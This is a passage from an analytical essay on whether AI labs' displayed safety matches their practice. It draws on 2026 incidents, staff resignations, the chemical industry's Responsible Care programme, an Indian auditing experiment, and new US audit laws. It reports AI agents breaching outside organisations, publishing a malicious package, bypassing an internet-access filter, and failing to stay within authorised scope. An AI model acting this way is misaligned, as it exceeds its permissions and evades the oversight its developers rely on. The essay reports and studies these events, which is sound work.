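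Anthropic's failures were smaller but started earlier. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

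In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to monitor records of internal use of ASL-3 models for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions" and respond promptly to alarms. It had since rewritten that section in more general terms. In February 2026, comprehensive central records of its AI development were still a goal. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and its disclosure. From the dates alone, we can't tell whether Anthropic missed the breach for most of that time or kept quiet about it. Anthropic made its disclosure soon after OpenAI's, so it may have searched its records only because a rival had been caught.

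Anthropic had the better reputation for safety, including the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and it still failed to contain its agents. That is a reason to doubt that reputation is a good guide to containment. But we can't rank the two labs by counting incidents. A lab that runs 10,000 tests with agents and reports all four escapes would look worse to the public than one that runs 1,000 tests and notices only one of its four escapes, even though agents escape ten times as often per test at the second lab.

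The same problem affects comparisons with labs that have weaker reputations. A lab with a failing grade that announced no escapes might have contained its agents well, run fewer of them, missed an escape, or kept one quiet. Incidents that the victim discovers, as Hugging Face did, are a fairer basis for comparison because they don't depend on the lab's candour, although someone still has to trace the attack to a lab.

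### The pauses that followed

OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

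OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* also reported that researchers had raised safety problems during the tests.

Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Version 3.0 of its policy would not have required a pause in a case like this, so the company did more than it had promised. Halting the evaluations prevented further escapes, but it also had a drawback for safety,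 because Anthropic learned less about what its models could do during the halt. An outsider who scored labs by the number of tests they ran would have given Anthropic a lower score for taking this precaution.

These costly steps don't distinguish careful labs from careless ones very well. After a public break-in, even a lab that cared little about safety would have reason to pause, to limit its legal liability and reassure customers. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't judge what a pause cost without knowing whether the lab left its computers idle or moved them to other profitable work.

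The shelved release is the most informative of these steps. OpenAI found that problem in its own tests, before the public could use the model, and shelved the launch because of it, which is roughly what a pause commitment is supposed to achieve. But after the earlier incidents, another escape would have been very embarrassing, so we don't know whether OpenAI would have made the same choice a year before.

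### What departing staff said

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so his testimony bears directly on the gap between displayed safety and actual practice. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

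Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry and aviation, and to develop a science that could guarantee control over autonomous systems. OpenAI answered only that it continues to improve its safety measures.

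In the passages these outlets quoted, Robinson did not accuse OpenAI of making false statements in its reports, and his criticism could hold even if every report was accurate. A report can accurately describe the tests a lab ran before a launch even if the schedule left too little time for them, so a reader could find no errors in it and still trust the lab too much.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His criticism, narrower than the headlines suggested, was that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the companies, whose researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Stanciuc (2026) pointed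 out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, relaying The Wall Street Journal, said he had moved to Anthropic for its safety reputation and had found its efforts sincere.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that it would have to cut corners as the race intensified. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, because he was criticising the company and had no shares in it, having left two months before his equity would have started to vest. But he had spent only four months there, in one part of the company, so he had little time to notice corner-cutting. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

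Neither company immediately answered Fortune's request for comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon in public. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Because Hubinger is responsible for this work, his admission is more informative than most outside criticism. It suggests that Anthropic could be as sincere about safety as it appears, and its safety practice could still fall short of what the technology requires.

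Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so the letter can't be tied to any decision, including the change to the scaling policy two weeks later. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected the revenue to erode those promises. They had not yet been tested when she left.

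Resignations are also a biased sample of what staff think. People who leave in alarm write essays, while those who are satisfied or waiting for shares to vest mostly stay and say less. Those who leave can also have a financial reason to keep quiet. From at least 2019 until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing their vested equity. An outsider who counted public complaints during those years would have overestimated how content OpenAI's staff were. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. If it keeps that promise, we should expect more complaints from its former staff than from those of an equally careful lab that requires such agreements.

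## Evidence from industries where practice was measured

Former employees of AI labs have seen the labs' safety practices, but there are few of them, and the most alarmed are the most likely to speak out. Researchers have had better evidence in other industries. Some tracked the emissions of thousands of factories for ten years. Others randomly varied what investors or job seekers learned about a company, or sent a second inspector to repeat the first one's measurements. Their results show how much people reward actual care rather than the appearance of it, and what happens to practice when someone checks it.

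### Investors who pay for impact, but not for more of it

*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) found that experienced investors will pay extra for a fund that reduces carbon emissions, but hardly any more for one that reduces them ten times as much. The details below come from the 2022 conference version, which reached the same conclusion.

Each investor chose between two funds with the same past return and risk. One fund also saved a stated amount of carbon dioxide for every €1,000 invested, and the researchers paid for verified emission cuts to make the statement true. The stated saving was 0.5 tonnes for some investors, chosen at random, and 5 tonnes for the others. The researchers varied the two funds' fees over seven questions to find the most each investor would pay for the greener fund. Ten randomly selected investors received a real €1,000 investment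 based on their answers, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully.

The main sample was 196 members of a Dutch association that protects investors' interests. On average, they would pay €42.49 for the fund that saved half a tonne of carbon and €48.78 for the one that saved 5 tonnes, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had paid in proportion to the carbon saved, they would have paid about €425 for the second fund.

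Afterwards, 95% of the investors could state the exact saving, and those who saw the larger one rated it as a more meaningful contribution. When the researchers varied the funds' past returns instead, another group of investors adjusted what they would pay roughly in proportion, from €12.82 for an extra half a percentage point a year to €121.22 for an extra 5 points. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, because wealthy people who specialised in investing for social impact were just as insensitive to the size of the saving.

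Investors were slightly more responsive to impact when they saw two green funds side by side, paying 28% more for the one with ten times the impact. But when the researchers cut both funds' savings to a tenth, investors would pay almost the same amounts as before, so they were paying for the better of the two funds on offer, however little good it did. The amount they would pay per tonne rose with how good they said they felt about their choice, and had little to do with their own estimates of what it costs to save a tonne. Heeb and colleagues warn that this gives financial companies a reason to sell products that feel good, and to arrange their range so that a weak product stands out as the greenest.

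If the people who fund AI labs behave the same way, a lab gains a lot by having a safety programme and very little by making it thorough. Scorecards should help somewhat because they compare labs with each other. But investors who used them would reward the most careful lab, whatever its absolute standard. If every lab halved its testing, the ranking would stay the same, and the rewards might too.

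The comparison with AI has an important weakness. The carbon savings benefited strangers, whereas a careless lab can lose its investors' money. The separate group that compared returns was very sensitive to them, so investors might reward safety more exactly if they expected accidents to hurt profits. This applies better to leaks, lawsuits and lost customers than to a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who own no shares. Heeb and colleagues also mention an experiment in which payments did rise in line with the benefit, but there the benefit was money that companies gave to charity, which an investor could compare directly with its cost. Nobody can yet estimate the benefit of an extra month of testing for biological risks in money.

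The investors in the sample were also private individuals, most of them around retirement age. The chipmakers and cloud companies that invest billions of dollars in AI labs can hire experts and ask for documents, so they may judge safety more carefully than the Dutch investors judged carbon, if they have a reason to.

### Workers who accept less from a responsible employer

Workers also reward the appearance of responsibility. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs on two websites. The employer was a real start-up on Elance, a marketplace for freelance professionals such as programmers and designers, and a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pennies. Only a random subset of the workers read about the employer's social responsibility before naming the pay they would accept.

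On Elance, workers who had read the message asked for 44% less pay than those who had not. On Mechanical Turk, the average request fell only slightly. But according to Burbano, the best performers there, who would otherwise have demanded higher pay than the rest, asked for no more than the others did.

This comes close to directly measuring the reward for display in the selection model. Both groups bid for the same job with the same employer, so the employer's conduct can't explain why one group asked for less. On Mechanical Turk, the company whose responsibility impressed the best workers was fictitious. Records of engineers moving between AI labs can't isolate the effect of display.

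The message may have worked because workers trust a socially responsible company more and expect it to treat them well, according to an account from Columbia Business School. An engineer might similarly be drawn to a lab's safety pledges as a sign of honest managers, without having any view on how the lab tests its models.

We shouldn't expect a discount of 44% at an AI lab. An engineer commits years to a lab, may turn down large offers elsewhere, and soon sees at least part of the lab's practice, whereas a freelancer risks only a few hours of work on a mistaken belief about an employer and may never discover the mistake. The finding about the best performers is more worrying for AI, because a few researchers can matter so much there. If the best researchers also respond most to a responsible image, a lab gains more from that image than we would estimate from average wages.

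### Responsible Care and the factories that joined it

People in the experiments rewarded displays of responsibility without knowing how the companies actually behaved. This could still have been reasonable if companies that display more responsibility usually behave better. The chemical industry's long record provides evidence on whether they do.

In the 1980s a series of accidents badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

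The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could meet it by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so.

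AI safety frameworks have much the same design. Most describe procedures more precisely than results, and the company that writes a framework usually decides whether it has complied.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated the emissions to expect from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry. The difference between a factory's actual and expected emissions measured how dirty it was for its size and branch.

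Members of Responsible Care were somewhat dirtier than similar non-members. The correlation between membership and excess emissions was 0.08, so the correlation between display (membership) and practice (lower emissions) was tiny, at about −0.08. In the model of selection on two linked traits, rewards for display raise practice only if the two are positively correlated. If investors or customers had favoured members, and the differences between firms had lasted, they would have moved business very slightly towards the dirtier firms.

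Members did not catch up either. Their excess emissions improved 0.045 units a year more slowly than those of non-members, about a twentieth of the typical spread between firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, they still found slower improvement during membership, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this stricter comparison relied on little data. The results are good evidence that membership had no sizeable benefit and weak evidence that it did harm.

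Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among companies outside the programme. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. Anyone who looked only at the industry's total would have missed this difference and concluded that the programme was a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

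As with the AI scorecards, the data were self-reported. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. But if each firm's reporting habits stayed constant, they wouldn't affect the comparison of each firm with itself over time, which showed no benefit from joining. The codes also covered protecting workers and preparing for emergencies, where members might have done better, but King and Lenox did not measure these.

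Dirtier firms may join for two reasons. King and Lenox argue that a shared standard works as a "smoke screen", because it makes companies look alike that would otherwise respond to pressure in different ways. It is also a kind of insurance, since a member can say after an accident that it was following accepted practice. Both benefits are greatest for firms with something to hide. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the resulting problems as adverse selection (poor performers join to look better), moral hazard (firms join and then make less effort) and free riding (firms leave the effort to others).

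King and Lenox also point out that the chemical companies had organised to protect their shared reputation. The public had clean air and water at stake, but a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, without changing what the factories emit.

### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

Voluntary programmes don't always fail in this way. King and Lenox note that earlier researchers had found many successes among people who share a fishery or a forest. Overfishing soon leaves everyone who shares a fishery with less to catch, so it harms them directly. Chemical companies mostly suffered from their pollution when it harmed their reputation. AI labs are somewhere in between, because a catastrophe would hurt their own staff and owners along with everyone else, but the everyday harm from carelessness affects them largely through bad publicity.

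The most relevant industrial success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies regulate one another. In a 1994 book about nuclear safety after the accident at Three Mile Island, Joseph Rees claimed that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, it had several advantages over Responsible Care. It covered fewer companies, government regulation had reduced the competition between them, and, most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored its peers. The institute twice sent its own assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

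The evidence for this success is much weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Rees studied one industry with a strong regulator, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the institute rather than the commission. Serious nuclear accidents are also so rare that a few years without one show little about safety. King and Lenox draw a hypothesis from the case, that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders" who know enough to spot poor performance and are independent enough to act on it.

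David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who wanted AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry, could point to some similarities. There are only a few frontier labs, and an accident at one would damage them all. But these labs compete hard for customers and staff, and most of their promises aren't backed by a regulator that could order a shutdown.

Responsible Care changed after the research came out. A defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He adds that effective programmes tend to have an outside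 threat that disciplines members, an impartial way of checking compliance (often by third parties), and a forum for revising the rules.

It is encouraging that the industry moved towards outside checks after King and Lenox measured practice and published an embarrassing result. But King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and a change in the rules does not show that emissions fell. The two researchers could measure practice only because the law already required every factory to report the same chemicals in the same way. They thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries.

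### Auditors who worked for the plants they inspected

A third-party check can also become mere display if the company chooses and pays the third party. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, a court ruling had required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and chemists and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor that filed false reports, and a plant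 that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

In practice, the reports had little credibility. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory look because it thought them useless. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

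Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
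- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

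The old system's reports on airborne particles were especially inaccurate. The auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that narrow range below it. So at least 52 of every 93 plants that the auditors reported as within the limit, more than half, were actually over it.

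The combined results for all pollutants show how much the new system changed. The figures in the table are derived from Duflo and colleagues' regressions.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the engineers' checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

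The new system removed about four fifths of the false clean readings without using better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so they evidently already knew how to do an honest audit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most. They think several would fail alone. A higher fee gives an unsupervised auditor no reason to be honest. As evidence, they cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Unannounced checks would do little if a plant could still choose its auditor, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning business.

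The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. At that point, reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system but not at the others. The bonus resembles the vigilant pay that Bova and colleagues recommended for inspectors of AI companies. Auditors could earn the bonus as easily at a clean plant as at a dirty one, so honest auditors did not earn less when plants improved.

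### From honest reports to cleaner water

Accurate reports are still a kind of display, but the new system also changed what the plants did. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Those under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

These plants were far over the legal limits. One common measure of waste in water is how much oxygen it uses up. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants that did not send their waste water on for further treatment averaged about 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in this measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself, but it would still leave the average plant at nearly five times the limit. That helps to explain why the share of readings within the law rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could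 be due to chance.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. A truthful report therefore carried far more risk for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. Honest auditing improved practice mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the report.

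The result for pollution is less certain than the result for auditing. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and the estimated effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of such readings. They argue that the readings were genuine because these plants had a record of violations. Air pollution hardly changed. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to file.

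Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if auditors and the engineers who checked them began to collude.

### From thousands of factories to a few labs

The conflict of interest in Gujarat could arise at any AI lab that chooses its own evaluator. Duflo and colleagues believed that it exists in every market for third-party audits, and in every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor. They mention research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

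An AI evaluator that takes no money from a lab still needs the lab's permission to test its next model. If it could lose that access by writing a harsh report, it has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who hopes to be rehired. A rule that guaranteed access would therefore matter as much as a central fund.

Random assignment of auditors is harder to apply to AI. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, and they measured standard pollutants with standard equipment. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model for dangerous capabilities, and each needs time to learn how a lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. They also expect auditors in a small market to guard their reputations more carefully, but say recent US history gives little reason to rely on that.

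Repeat checks would suit some AI audits better than others. A second team can attack the same version of a model with the same tools and see whether it gets similar results, but it can't so easily repeat a judgement that a lab's security would stop a foreign intelligence service. Surprise visits would clearly help, because a lab that knows which week its evaluator will look at its security or monitoring can prepare for that week. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters just for the day.

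There are too few AI labs for a study like King and Lenox's. Even with thousands of factories, their main model explained only about 7% of the variation in firms' improvement, because emissions vary with accidents, maintenance and new equipment. But having few members could make the programme work better. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that in a small group, one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. A leading AI lab with much to lose from an industry-wide scandal might be in that position, as the chemical company Du Pont was.

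The most important difference is that factories pollute every day, while AI catastrophes, if they come, will be rare. King and Lenox used emissions partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless lab has a 3% chance. The careful lab has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the careless lab has a 74% chance. An observer who initially thought a lab equally likely to be careful or careless should, after ten years without an accident, raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 55%.

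Outsiders who want to measure a lab's safety practice will need to track something that happens more often than major failures, as King and Lenox did. They might count how many times in a thousand test runs an agent reaches a network it should not, or measure how long the lab takes to notice. Someone outside the lab would have to do the counting or check it without warning. But frequent small failures may not predict rare large ones. A chemical plant can cut its daily emissions and still be unprepared for an explosion. Similarly, a lab could stop nearly all minor escapes by its agents without learning whether it could contain a much more capable model.

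## Rules and checks that could tie display to practice

US law required factories to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could check whether members of Responsible Care polluted less than other firms. AI labs have mostly decided for themselves what to report about their safety practice. That began to change in 2026. Illinois passed the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices, and California sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about how it tests its models.

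### What a false claim has to cost

Suppose a false safety claim is worth 100 to a lab in investment, sales and goodwill. To deter such a claim, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 100. The penalty must therefore be more than 1,000 if outsiders catch one false claim in ten, or more than 200 if they catch half.

The fines in the new US laws are far too small for claims worth millions. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer follows its own safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

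| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the claim is worth $100 million | Most valuable claim that a $1 million fine deters | Most valuable claim that a $3 million fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 50% | $200 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue would cover the larger fine in under half an hour. Fines could add up if a court counted every false statement as a separate violation, but only 68 or more violations at the maximum rate would exceed $200 million. The state would also have to prove its case, and the ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. If outsiders catch half of all false claims and the state wins half of those cases, the penalty must be more than four times what a false claim is worth to the developer to outweigh the expected gain.

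The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. A developer of general-purpose models that breaks its duties under the Act or gives regulators misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. On yearly revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's recent rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion. A fine that large would deter a false claim worth up to $200 million if the chance of detection were 10%, or up to $1 billion if it were 50%.

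Exposure can also cost a lab more than the fine. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements that lose them money. Its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so a 1% fall would cost shareholders $11 billion. A small fine might be enough to deter a lab from lying if it came with a public finding that people believed. The deterrent would then depend mostly on how likely someone is to discover the lie.

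### Published frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resemble the Illinois law. All three put their main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. The comparison below combines details from three law firms' accounts: *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and Wilson Sonsini's.

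| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, and safety staff can sue over retaliation | None in this law | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |

From 2028, Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes the published policy enforceable. The developer must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic would probably have had to explain publicly in 2025 why it dropped its promise to write ASL-4 tests early. But a lab could still loosen its framework. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 would have been legal, since the company published the new policy and its reasons.

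A lab can also protect itself by promising little. Illinois lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company, but leaves the thresholds to the developer. The state can check whether a lab stopped training at the exact test result its framework named, but it has almost nothing to check if the lab said only that it "may consider" stopping. So the law creates more legal risk for labs with more precise frameworks.

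The revenue threshold exempts some labs from the framework and audit requirements. Safe Superintelligence had no product on the market in 2026, so it presumably earns far less than $500 million. If it trained a large enough model, it would have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a framework or an audit. The state would therefore learn less about it than about the other safety-founded labs, which have already told the public more.

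In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate and adversarially test them, secure them and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank, prefers such rules to standards that the companies set themselves. He accepted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but warned against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". The leading US labs face a threat from cheaper Chinese models, so they have a commercial reason to favour rules that their competitors would struggle to meet.

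### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties. It will also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

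An audit like this could show whether a lab does what its framework describes, which outsiders mostly can't see now, but it wouldn't show whether the framework is any good. A lab could get a clean report by following a lax framework exactly, while one that did far more testing under an ambitious framework might still get a list of deviations. If investors looked only for clean reports, the audit would become another display of safety, and labs would have a reason to relax their frameworks before an audit.

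Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The Act forbids either one to have a financial interest in the other and doesn't let the payment depend on the result. But it doesn't assign auditors at random, limit how long a developer can keep the same one, or require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks. It also doesn't define a financial interest, so a consultancy that sells a lab other services might still qualify as its auditor.

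Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of these. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early attempt at something like an audit. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts.

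Anthropic has identified similar weaknesses in the AI systems that labs use to grade safety tests. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, these systems can overlook harmful information and favour long answers and models from their own developer. An auditor that used one lab's model to examine another lab would have to allow for the model's bias towards its own developer.

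### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike the Illinois audit, the labs' own pledges cover how a lab develops its models as well as whether it follows its framework. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with roughly the access an employee has, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Outside testers had often received only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports its case, since the attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

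Negotiations over the evaluators' freedom were difficult. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

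Ten days later, Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

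Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It has three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on the lowest level. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to offend the company.

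Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a government and have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though labs have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

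OpenAI announced a more restricted pilot on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made separate arrangements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can freely talk to |
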